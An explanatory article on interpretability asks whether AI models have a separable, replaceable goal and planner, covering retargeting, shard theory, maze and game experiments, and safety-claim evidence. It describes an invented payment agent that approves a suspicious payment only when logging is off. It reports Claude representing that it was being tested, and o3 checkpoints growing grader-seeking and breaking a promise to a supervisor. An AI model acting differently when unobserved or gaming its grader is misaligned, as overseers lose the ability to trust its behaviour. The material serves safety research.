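# Interpreting AI models that have no separate goal or planner to find

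## Models with many drives and no single goal

Interpretability research tries to explain a trained AI model by examining the computation inside it. Chatbots and software agents run on neural networks, whose behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights. An automatic training process adjusts these weights until the outputs are good. No engineer writes the rules that the network ends up following, so its developers can't look up what it is trying to achieve, or whether it is trying to achieve anything.

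One plan for making AI models safe is to use interpretability to locate a model's goal and the process that plans towards it, then check the goal or replace it. This plan assumes that the model has an internal representation of its goal and a separate process that searches for actions to reach it, so that someone could replace the goal and the search would still work. But a model's competence might instead come from a great many learned habits and drives, each of which matters only in some situations. Researchers would then need to look for something other than a goal and a planner.

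### From input to activations to output

A language model first cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position on its own. Neither block overwrites what it receives: it computes something from the current vector and adds the result. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the step from layer $l$ to the next as follows, leaving out a normalisation step:

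$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It picks a token with a high score, appends it to the text and repeats the process. In an agent, surrounding software reads the text and carries out any action it names, such as approving a payment.

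Activations are the numbers a network computes internally for each input, using weights that stay fixed after training. Since every block only adds to the running vector, the final vector is the starting vector plus all the contributions, and a researcher can ask how much each component contributed to a particular token's score.

Arithmetic provides a simple example of reading an activation. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They trained probes, small classifiers that predict the answer from the activations at one layer and one position, choosing among 1,000 possibilities. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, the probes were accurate only at the last position in the prompt, and only from layer 16 onwards. So from that layer on, the activations at the last position contain the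 answer, 158, in a form that a simple classifier can read.

A successful probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information. To find out, researchers make a causal intervention, changing an activation or an input and observing what happens to the output. In one such method, called activation patching, Nikankin and colleagues ran the model on an unrelated prompt such as "21 + 17 =" and stored its activations. Then they ran "226 − 68 =" and, partway through, replaced the activation of a single component with the stored one. If 158 became less probable, or 38 more probable, that component mattered to the calculation. Most of the feed-forward blocks mattered, but very few of the attention heads (the separate units within an attention block) did. When the researchers kept only the important components and set everything else to its average value, the model retained 96% of its performance.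 Patching results need careful interpretation because, as *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) points out, they depend on which two prompts researchers contrast, how much of the network they swap, and how they measure the change in behaviour.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trained one copy of the company's model Claude to describe an activation in words, and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. For 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark, but less than 1% of real conversations, the descriptions indicated that Claude thought it was being tested. Some descriptions contained invented details, and Anthropic advises checking them by independent methods.

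### Retargeting the search

If researchers can read and change a model's activations, they could try to change the goal itself. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), made the plainest version of this proposal, "Just Retarget the Search", in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). By search he means an internal process that looks for plans leading to some target. The search is retargetable if it works for any target it is given, as a route planner works for any address. He proposes finding the model's internal concept for what we want it to aim at, finding the search process, and rewiring the search to aim at that concept.

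Wentworth states two assumptions. The first, a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that a capable model ends up with concepts close enough to ours to contain a usable target, such as human values, what the user intends, or corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The second is that training produces a general-purpose, retargetable search. For this he relies on the argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) that training can produce models that are themselves optimisers.

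Alignment researchers often divide their problem in two: choosing an objective that captures what people want (outer alignment), and getting the trained model to pursue only that objective (inner alignment). Retargeting is attractive because it would remove the inner problem, since someone would set the model's target by hand. The outer problem would remain, and Wentworth doubted that the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He also expected that developers would have to compose the target in the model's internal language, since it might not already exist there, and repeat the operation during training. He added that if either of the method's assumptions failed, many rival schemes would suffer too, and the system might not be very dangerous anyway.

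Retargeting is still the last step of his programme. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) names abstraction as the main bottleneck and calls it a wide-open question how a network represents the structure of its environment.

The assumption about search drew the sharper criticism. In the discussion under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued that search takes far more computation than heuristics and that training selects strongly for efficiency. A model limited to 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, so its choice would depend mostly on how it generated those plans. Changing the target of the final comparison would leave the plan generator unchanged. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, which does search but gets its speed from specialised knowledge about winning. Most of that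 knowledge would be useless for maximising the number of pawns it ever holds.

Wentworth replied that good shortcuts needn't be specific to one goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the exit, ignoring walls, is a helpful estimate for any start and any exit. He pictured a search routine that calls itself on subproblems, so that only the outermost call needs a new target. Shah granted that a trained program could have this design, but he still expected real systems to be closely tuned to their training domains, with search playing a minor role.

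They also disagreed about people. Shah doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult human, even with the tools to read and edit the brain. Wentworth thought it would work, and listed tasks a colleague had recently completed, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. But he conceded that most people spend little of their time using the ability these tasks required and "mostly just operate out of cache".

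### Shard theory

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 to explain human values and what training does to neural networks, holds roughly that minds normally operate out of cache. A shard is a learned drive that is active in some contexts and pulls decisions towards one kind of outcome. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was then a postdoc, uses friendship as an example. Someone sees a friend smile, and the brain's reward system responds. Learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet or to tell a joke. After enough of these episodes, the person has a drive that favours spending time with friends, even though no one installed "maximise friendship" as an aim.

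A mind built this way has many drives, and the situation determines which are active. A baby with one drive towards juice and another towards interesting adults may go back and forth between them. This is unsurprising given the two drives, though it would look irrational if the baby had a single goal.

In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope said he somewhat doubts that any procedure exists for aligning a system to an arbitrary goal, though he doesn't hold this view very strongly. His doubt bears directly on retargeting. He sees goals, so far as there are any, as by-products of learning. He also thinks human values lie partly in which plans occur to people at all. Someone thinking about how to get their mother out of a burning building imagines a fire crew carrying her out, without first imagining and rejecting an explosion that throws her body clear. This is close to Shah's point about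 plan generators. If values lie partly in what comes to mind, there is no single place where one could overwrite them.

Shard theory allows for trained models that plan. In its usual form, the drives push a shared planner towards the plans they favour. Its proponents expect the more strategic drives to crowd out the others over time, which could leave the model with something much more like a single goal. In 2022 the theory had no exact definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network, although Turner later reported evidence of several context-dependent drives in a network that solves mazes.

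### Heuristics, drives and goals

The retargeting debate and shard theory both use everyday words that are easy to confuse with one another. An office that pays invoices is a convenient example for distinguishing them.

A contextual heuristic is a learned rule that pushes towards certain outputs when certain cues are present, without representing any overall aim. One example is "lean towards approval when the message contains the word 'urgent'." This rule operates the same way whether or not approval benefits anyone.

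A drive is organised around a kind of outcome. A clerk with a drive to keep suppliers happy might approve an invoice, chase a missing signature or apologise for a delay, all of which help produce that outcome. The drive is still local, because it has no effect when the clerk is choosing office furniture.

For retargeting, a goal is a representation of what the system aims at, which a planner can use in any context. If the goal is to lose as little money as possible to fraud, the planner can compare the likely consequences of approving a payment, rejecting it and phoning the supplier. If the same planner were given a different goal, it would compare the same options but choose differently.

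A heuristic, a drive and a planner with a goal behave differently when circumstances change. Suppose approving an invoice no longer leads to payment because the bank now requires a second form. The heuristic keeps approving invoices. The drive may shift to another learned way of satisfying suppliers, if there is one. A planner with a goal can work out that the form is needed, even if no such form appeared in training.

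### An agent that approves payments

Consider an invented agent that only has heuristics. It receives payment requests and approves or rejects them, and three cues affect its decision: whether the supplier is known ($K$), whether the request is urgent ($U$), and whether the system is logging the agent's decisions ($L$). Each cue is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The agent computes

$$\text{score} = -1 + 4K + 2U - 2L$$

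and approves if the score is above zero.

| Request | Logging on | Logging off |
|---|---|---|
| Known supplier, not urgent | 1, approve | 3, approve |
| Known supplier, urgent | 3, approve | 5, approve |
| Unknown supplier, not urgent | −3, reject | −1, reject |
| Unknown supplier, urgent | −1, reject | 1, approve |

Training could plausibly produce these numbers. Known suppliers may have been mostly honest, and people may have complained when urgent requests had to wait. If reviewers could trace a bad approval only when there was a log, training would have penalised approvals more heavily with logging on.

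Logging changes the decision in only one row, the urgent request from a stranger, which is also the typical form of an invoice fraud. Nothing in the formula amounts to wanting to let doubtful payments through, although an auditor who saw this pattern might well conclude that the agent wants to do so and knows when nobody is recording. The 4 and the 2 are weights on cues that push towards approval, the −2 makes logging push against it, and the −1 pushes against it in every case. None of the terms refers to money lost, a supplier paid or getting caught, and the agent never predicts what will follow from its decision.

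The score can't serve as the target in Wentworth's plan, because the agent's entire competence is in the formula's weights, and there is no separate planner that would keep working if someone replaced the score. One could still call the score a goal because it always determines the agent's action, but in that sense every decision rule has a goal, including a thermostat's.

Its behaviour can still be changed, but removing the logging term makes it worse. The agent then acts the same whether or not anyone is recording, but the urgent stranger scores 1 in both columns, so the agent approves the suspicious payment every time. Cutting the urgency weight from 2 to 0.5 works better because the stranger's score drops to −0.5 with logging off, and the agent still pays known suppliers.

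Real agents are far more complicated, and many write out a plan in words before they act. But real models do sometimes work by adding up cues. When Nikankin and colleagues looked at individual neurons (single units in the feed-forward blocks) in Llama 3 8B, they found no general procedure for subtraction. One neuron was strongly active whenever the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180. Others responded to other numerical patterns. Each neuron whose pattern matched "226 − 68 =" raised the score of 158 a little, and together they gave it the highest score. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough for correct answers, and the researchers could match 91% of the most important neurons to a simple rule of this type. They call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics". It is good evidence that many narrow rules added together can produce competence that looks like a general method.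 However, the prompts were only four tokens long and the models could not reason in writing, so the result doesn't show how a current agent chooses its actions over a long task.

Evidence about longer tasks comes mostly from behaviour. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same questions repeatedly, usually at least 30 times. They split the models' errors into bias, which is consistent error such as picking the same wrong answer each time, and variance, which is error that changes between attempts. Across science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, the share of error due to variance grew as models reasoned longer or took more actions. In one model family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions and, in a noisier trend, less consistent on the hardest. The researchers infer that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial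 accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

That fits a picture of many competing drives, but scattered errors are only weak evidence that a model lacks a goal, and consistent errors are only weak evidence that it has one. The payment agent always gives the same answer to the same request, so all of its errors count as bias, yet it has no goal. A planner with a definite goal could make mistakes in a long computation and fail differently each time. The consistency of a model's outputs is therefore a poor guide to whether the mechanism producing them has a separable goal and planner.

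### Five other things to look for

The question "what does it want?" has no useful answer for the payment agent, but several other questions do. To explain a particular decision, researchers can look for decision-relevant features, the properties represented in the activations whose change alters the model's choice. Mapping the model's dispositions, its tendencies to act in certain ways in certain classes of contexts, shows where its behaviour changes, as it does for urgent strangers once logging is off. Researchers can also read the model's world-model beliefs, which are what it represents as true of its situation and uses in its computation, for instance that nobody is recording. Steering many weak influences together aims to shift behaviour when there is no single target to rewrite and each adjustment may upset some other case. Flagging mechanistic anomalies, outputs that may look normal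 but that a different internal process produced, is meant to show whether an ordinary-looking approval came about in the usual way.

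## Testing whether a model has a goal and planner that can be separated

Researchers can test whether a model has a separate goal before they give up on replacing it. If the goal and planner are separable, a single representation of the goal should influence the model's choices in every context. Replacing that representation should change what the model pursues in all of those contexts and leave it as competent as before. The model should also compute the consequences of its possible actions before it chooses one.

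It makes sense to run the tests in that order, because without a shared target there is nothing to replace. A successful replacement doesn't prove that the model plans. You can redirect a moth by moving the lamp it is flying towards, even though the moth isn't planning. A system can also plan without having a goal that can be replaced. For example, a chess program could work out the consequences of every move while its standard for a good position is spread throughout the calculation, so that nobody could substitute a different aim.

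| Test | Pass | Partial pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared target | Changing one representation alters choices in every context where the target matters | The representation matters only in some contexts, or several work side by side | Unrelated cues drive the choices, or the model makes no use of the representation |
| Replacement | The model pursues any new target about as well as the old one | Only some targets work, or older drives still win in some contexts | Behaviour stays the same or falls apart |
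| Look-ahead | The model represents outcomes of actions it hasn't taken, and changing those outcomes changes its choice | Researchers can read future steps in the activations but can't show that the model uses them | Present cues settle the choice |

The payment agent fails all three tests because its formula contains no target and no predictions. Most of the trained networks that researchers have examined fall in the middle column.

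### A network that looks for cheese

Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small network that finds its way through mazes to a piece of cheese. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things out and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines what the network learned. The network has 3.5 million weights, far fewer than today's language models, so its value now is as a worked example.

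The network sees an image of the maze and moves one square at a time. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right, so going to the cheese and going to the corner earned the same reward. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the network is still competent but pursues something its designers didn't intend.

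These mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest route between any two squares. The routes to the cheese and to the corner run together at first and then part at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to make this choice. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so anyone who always guessed "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model did better, with 82.4% accuracy, using three features of each maze:

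- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The greater any of these distances, the less likely the network was to go for the cheese. Its choice therefore depends on the context, although the three features leave more than a sixth of the choices unexplained.

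The last feature is the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. Walls can make a nearby piece of cheese a long walk away, so a planner looking for the shortest route should use only the number of steps. If the straight-line distance also matters, seeing cheese close by may activate the drive towards it. The evidence for this is thin, however, because dropping the feature lowers the accuracy only to 81.7%. Mini and colleagues also ran the analysis on 13 networks, each trained with a different region for the cheese. Increasing either of the other two distances made cheese-seeking less likely in all 13 networks, but increasing the straight-line distance did so in only nine.

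These statistics can't show whether the network has two drives or one planner, because a planner that valued both the cheese and the corner, and penalized long paths, could produce a similar pattern. Researchers have to look inside the network to tell which it has.

### Editing where the network goes

About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels and found 11 that had high values wherever the cheese was.

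To test whether the network uses these channels to locate the cheese, the researchers replaced the activations in all 11 with activations from another maze. If the channels contribute only the cheese's location, using activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, the most likely move at the decision square changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in different places. So the channels mostly convey where the cheese is, but they also affect the choice in other ways.

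A broader measurement gave a weaker result. The researchers averaged the change in the network's action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes. Activations from mazes with cheese at a random location changed the probabilities by 1.26% on average, and activations from mazes with cheese in the same location changed them by 0.88%. For 11 other random channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. An average over all squares could hide large changes at a few important junctions, but the gap between 1.26% and 0.88% is smaller than one would expect if the channels only tracked cheese.

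In the replacement test, Mini and colleagues changed only one of 32,768 activations. They set an activation in channel 55, one of the cheese-tracking channels, to a large positive value. The network then often moved to the corresponding part of the maze instead of the real cheese.

To measure how well this works, they removed the cheese, aimed the network at each square in turn, and calculated

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left( \prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i) \right)^{1/t}$$

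Here $t$ is the number of steps on the shortest route to the target, and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the network makes the correct move at step $i$. The result is a kind of average probability per step. In 13 × 13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. These aren't success rates for whole routes. A network that made each correct move with probability 0.695 would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move about 2.6% of the time.

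Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find. The edits also worked less well the further the target was from the route to the top-right corner. When the researchers substituted activations from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the network still usually went to the top right.

They also tried steering vectors, directions that they added to the activations to push behaviour one way. To make a "cheese vector" $v$, they ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They then replaced the activations $x$ with

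$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

In 100 mazes, subtracting the vector ($\alpha = -1$) made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it ($\alpha = +1$) had no effect. The researchers also made a "top-right vector" by comparing a maze that had an open path to the extreme top-right corner with one that didn't. Adding this vector drew the network to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the network away. Subtracting the first vector while adding the second made the network ignore the cheese and go to the corner. The researchers hadn't expected the two changes to combine so easily.

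This supports the idea of two drives that researchers can adjust separately. But subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The vector seems to stop the network from detecting cheese at one location, and it doesn't control how strongly the network seeks cheese in general.

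### Between a planner and a bundle of habits

Mini and colleagues describe the network's goal representations as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". Being retargetable fits Wentworth's picture, while being redundant and distributed fits shard theory better.

The network partly passes the shared-target test. The cheese's location influences its moves in many mazes, but at least 11 channels track that location, and in some contexts the network's tendency to head towards the corner overrides them. The network also partly passes the replacement test, since the edits redirect it to some places much more reliably than to others. The experiments didn't test whether it predicts the consequences of its moves.

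Another reason to be cautious about the word "retargetable" is that editing channel 55 changes only where the network acts as if the cheese were. The network still goes for cheese, whereas Wentworth's proposal requires the same machinery to serve a different kind of aim. A planner and a bundle of drives would both follow a false cheese signal, so this edit doesn't distinguish between them.

Still, the network has more structure than the payment agent. It learned to go to cheese in one corner of the maze, but it can also go to cheese, or to a location marked by an edited activation, where cheese never appeared in training. It can evidently reuse some of the computation that turns a location into a series of moves.

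### Swapping goals in a survival game

In *Searching for Goals*, an experiment directly inspired by Wentworth's proposal, researchers tried to change the kind of aim an agent had. They trained the agent, which had about 5 million weights, to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft in which players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters.

They first trained probes to read the agent's current subgoal from its activations. The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the state of the game. In Craftax, the surroundings and the inventory usually make the sensible next step obvious, so a probe can predict the agent's subgoal even if the agent doesn't represent it. Adding the probes' directions to the activations didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

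Changing the weights worked better. The researchers trained a copy of the agent further with a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows. They then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough to make the original agent as good at the new task as the retrained copy.

The researchers suspect that the extra training only strengthened reflexes the agent already had, such as a set of heuristics for hunting cows, although the swapped weights might look like a small, replaceable goal module. They found separate sets of weights for separate goals, and no common set that they could direct at any target. Giving the agent a new goal by this method requires first training an agent for that goal. The swap also gave no sign of long-term planning.

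### Networks that look ahead

Other small networks do seem to plan. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Papers by Taufeeque and colleagues (2024 and 2025) and Bush and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that learned the game without a built-in planner. According to the summary in *Searching for Goals*, the agent had learned bidirectional search, a form of planning that works forwards from the current position and backwards from the desired one.

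This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce look-ahead when a task calls for it. It is weaker evidence about whether the agent has a separable goal, because there is no practical way to give the agent a different target in this game. The agent could be a general planner, or its planning method could work only for pushing boxes.

Planning can also be easy to overlook. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained agents to forage in procedurally generated arenas. The agents learned to explore systematically, remember patches of food and plan implicitly, but the researchers could detect these abilities only with analysis methods borrowed from neuroscience.

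### A language model and a useless key

Language-model agents are harder to assess, partly because they can plan in writing. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it acts. They gave it a text map of a grid and asked it to walk to a goal square, one move at a time.

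The model made optimal moves 97.3% of the time on 7 × 7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15 × 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no statistically significant difference, as one would expect if the model responds to the goal's position and not to quirks of the layout.

The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards it. In another layout, a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes to the goal, and the model picked it up 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of attempts, compared with 75.5% on the same grid without a key, but with about 100 attempts in each condition, that difference could easily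 be chance.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt doesn't always suppress this association. If so, the model's tendency to go towards keys is a contextual heuristic that operates alongside whatever gets it to the goal.

The researchers also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. On 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe identified 39.1% of the squares correctly, and a small neural network probe identified 75.7%. The reconstructed maps were blurry and showed walls poorly, but on average they placed the model and its goal less than two squares from their true positions, even on the largest grids.

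The researchers used these maps to test whether the model's mistakes would have been correct moves if the maps were accurate. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many errors came from a faulty map rather than the lack of a goal. But more of the model's moves overall were optimal on the true grid (about 87%) than on the reconstruction (82.5%). Arghal and colleagues think this may be because they had to assign each blurred position to a single square.

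Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 66.5% of the time using activations recorded after the model had reasoned, up from 41.5% using activations from before. It was less accurate on longer plans, getting the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases using the activations from before reasoning. Random guessing would get about 0.1%, but that is easy to beat because a route often repeats the same move several times.

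None of this shows that the model acts on the map or the plan. In preliminary experiments, the researchers patched in activations from a grid with the model or the goal in a different place. The model's choices changed only when they patched all layers at once, either at the grid tokens or at the token just before the move. Patching every layer at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid. Patching a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect. The model behaves much as if it had a stable target, but nobody has yet found a representation of that target that they can replace.

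### Why search is hard to look for

These experiments would be easier to interpret if researchers agreed on what counts as search. *Searching for Searching for Search*, an essay written mostly in 2022, tries to define search but ends up doubting that looking for it is worthwhile.

It starts from Abram Demski's distinction between selection and control. A selection process evaluates many options and takes the best, while a control process produces a single option by following a rule, as a thermostat does. But one could also describe the thermostat as searching over two options, "up" and "down". The distinction is even less clear for neural networks, because a single pass through a network has a fixed number of steps, so the network can't run an open-ended search and has to approximate one with a series of heuristics.

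Searches also differ in what they search over. One might compare possible actions, while another works back from good outcomes to the actions that lead to them, or looks for chokepoints in a maze. A search can generate random options and keep the best, gradually improve one option, or repeatedly discard half of the possibilities. A definition broad enough to include all of these amounts to "generate some options, keep revising them, and finish with one action". The essay calls its own version of this definition "useless".

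With a narrower definition, such as scoring a list of candidate moves, researchers would know what to look for, but they would miss any network that does something else. The essay suggests looking for smaller steps, such as evaluating an option or removing one from consideration. These can also be ambiguous, since merging two options has the same result as modifying one and deleting the other. The essay also warns that most learned searches may have no consistent objective, in which case finding the search wouldn't reveal a goal.

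Failing to find a planner is weak evidence that there isn't one. If Arghal and colleagues had used only linear probes, they might have concluded that GPT-OSS-20B barely represents the grid. The Craftax probes could detect only the goals the researchers had thought of, and only if the agent represented them linearly. A planner might also be active only in situations no one tested, or operate through the model's written reasoning over many forward passes.

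A negative result shows only that a particular method found no planner of a particular kind in the layers and situations it covered. The result would be more persuasive if the same method had found a planner in a network that does plan, such as the Sokoban agent.

### Does broader training produce a single goal?

A result about one model may not hold for its successor, or for the same model after more training. Proponents of shard theory themselves expect the more strategic drives to displace the rest. If training on a wider range of tasks has that effect, a model that begins with many local drives could end up with something closer to one goal.

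Habits can disappear as training continues. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent trained with cheese in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if possible, and in the end it went straight to the cheese wherever it was. This final behaviour is more consistent, but it could come from a single drive as easily as from a planner.

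Other researchers are trying to predict which tendencies training will strengthen. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Its usual form is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\text{E}(w \, \Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

where $z$ is the level of the trait in an individual, $w$ is the individual's fitness, and bars denote averages. The first term describes selection: a trait spreads if the individuals that have it do better, even if the trait isn't the cause. The second describes changes in the trait as parents pass it on. In reinforcement learning, reward takes the place of fitness. The researchers trained a language model on school mathematics problems and held the second term at zero. Whether an internal feature went along with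 high or low reward at the start was associated with whether training then strengthened or weakened it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, describes a related framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common. Arguments about how traits spread have so far been mostly qualitative, and such measurements would let researchers compare and test them.

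*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse training makes a model more likely to seek reward, meaning that it reasons about what will earn reward and acts accordingly. An example with invented numbers shows why this might happen. Suppose training consists of 1,000 episodes divided equally among 10 tasks. A trick that works on only one task can earn reward in 100 episodes. If the same 1,000 episodes are divided among 500 tasks, the trick can earn reward in only two. A strategy that works on every task can earn reward in all 1,000 episodes in both cases. In the paper's mathematical toy model, sufficiently diverse training can make reasoning about reward dominant even if it is very rare at first.

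Reward-seeking seems to have increased during the training of one real model, OpenAI's o3, although the evidence doesn't isolate the effect of variety. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, which didn't include safety training. It examined whether the model was coming to pursue whatever was rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. This is hard to observe directly, because a model that pursues reward and a model that pursues what its developers intend act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

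The researchers therefore made them disagree. They trained two copies of each version on invented articles and papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain coding style and that users prefer the opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. If $f$ is the style, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader likes } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader dislikes } f)$$

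where each rate is how often the copy uses $f$, and the other party always has the opposite preference. A large positive gap means the model sides with the grader. As a check, they applied the method to models that they had deliberately trained to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

In the o3 run, the gap tended to grow during training, while gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed small. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), also reports a test of honesty in which the model could complete a task only by breaking an explicit promise to its supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards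 honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

This resembles a successful replacement test, since changing what the model believes the grader wants changes what the model does. However, the researchers changed the belief through further training and didn't locate a target inside the model. A learned rule such as "do what gets rewarded here" could produce the same result without a general planner. Højmark and colleagues also think reward-seeking can depend on context. A model might reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training and rely on other heuristics in ordinary conversation.

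The trend may not be universal either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. The models and their training differ, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is evidence against assuming that all reinforcement learning makes models more reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues recommend checking for reward-seeking at several points during training. The same advice applies to anyone whose safety case assumes that a model has no single goal, because a model could fail all three tests early in training and pass them later.

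## What a safety claim must say when there is no goal to inspect

If researchers knew a model's goal, they could predict what it would do in situations they had never tested. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay that questions some arguments about AI risk, gives the example of a rat that still heads for the food when experimenters change its starting position. An observer can predict this by assuming the rat wants food, but not by assuming it repeats a fixed series of movements.

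A known goal would be just as useful in an AI that approves payments. If the goal was to minimize losses from fraud, auditors could expect the AI to treat a new kind of scam as suspicious, even if their tests contained nothing like it. They would also have to assume that the planner was competent and that nothing else in the model could override it.

The invented payment agent has no goal, so its auditors need another basis for prediction. Its three cues allow only eight possible requests, so the auditors could cover every situation by trying them all. They could also cover the internal causes by reading the agent's formula, whose four numbers determine its response to every request. The coverage of a piece of evidence is the range of situations or causes it applies to. Full coverage is easy here but very hard for real models. Forty cues would make about 1.1 trillion combinations, and a network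 with billions of weights has no short formula to read.

### Four claims and the evidence they need

A safety claim about a model without a known goal should specify what its evidence covers. Four kinds of claim are easy to confuse.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Urgency caused the agent to approve this invoice | An intervention that changes only the urgency and reverses the decision |
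| Rate | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 of this company's invoices lead to a bad approval | Independent samples of those invoices, and a reliable way to recognise a bad approval |
| Completeness | Nothing except these three cues affects the agent's decisions | An account of the whole computation, including the parts that supposedly don't matter |
| Universal | No possible request leads to a bad approval | A check of every input, or a proof |

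The causal claim is the most modest. With logging off, an urgent request from a stranger scores 1, and the agent approves it. Without the urgency, the score is −1 and the agent rejects the request, so urgency caused the approval. But the lack of logging caused it too, since turning logging on also lowers the score to −1. The result also doesn't apply to known suppliers, whom the agent pays whether or not the request is urgent.

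A universal claim is strictly stronger than a rate claim. If no input produces a failure, the failure rate is zero on every distribution, but a low rate on one distribution still allows failures on rare inputs or in other settings. Causal and rate claims don't imply each other. Auditors can know why the agent approved one invoice without knowing how often it makes mistakes, or the reverse.

A completeness claim is stronger than a causal claim if it includes a full account of how the listed parts work, because anyone could then calculate what would have changed a given decision. But it doesn't imply that the model is safe. The payment agent's formula describes the agent completely, and it shows that the agent approves suspicious invoices. To make a universal claim, auditors must also show that the listed parts never produce the failure. A universal claim doesn't imply completeness either,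 since a model could behave well on every input for reasons nobody understands.

### What a run of clean tests can show

Most safety testing supports rate claims. Suppose a model fails each test with an unknown probability $p$, and the tests are independent samples from one distribution. The probability of $n$ tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To get an upper limit with 95% confidence, we find the value of $p$ at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

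$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Taking logarithms gives $\ln(1-p) = \ln(0.05)/n \approx -3/n$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the limit is about $3/n$.

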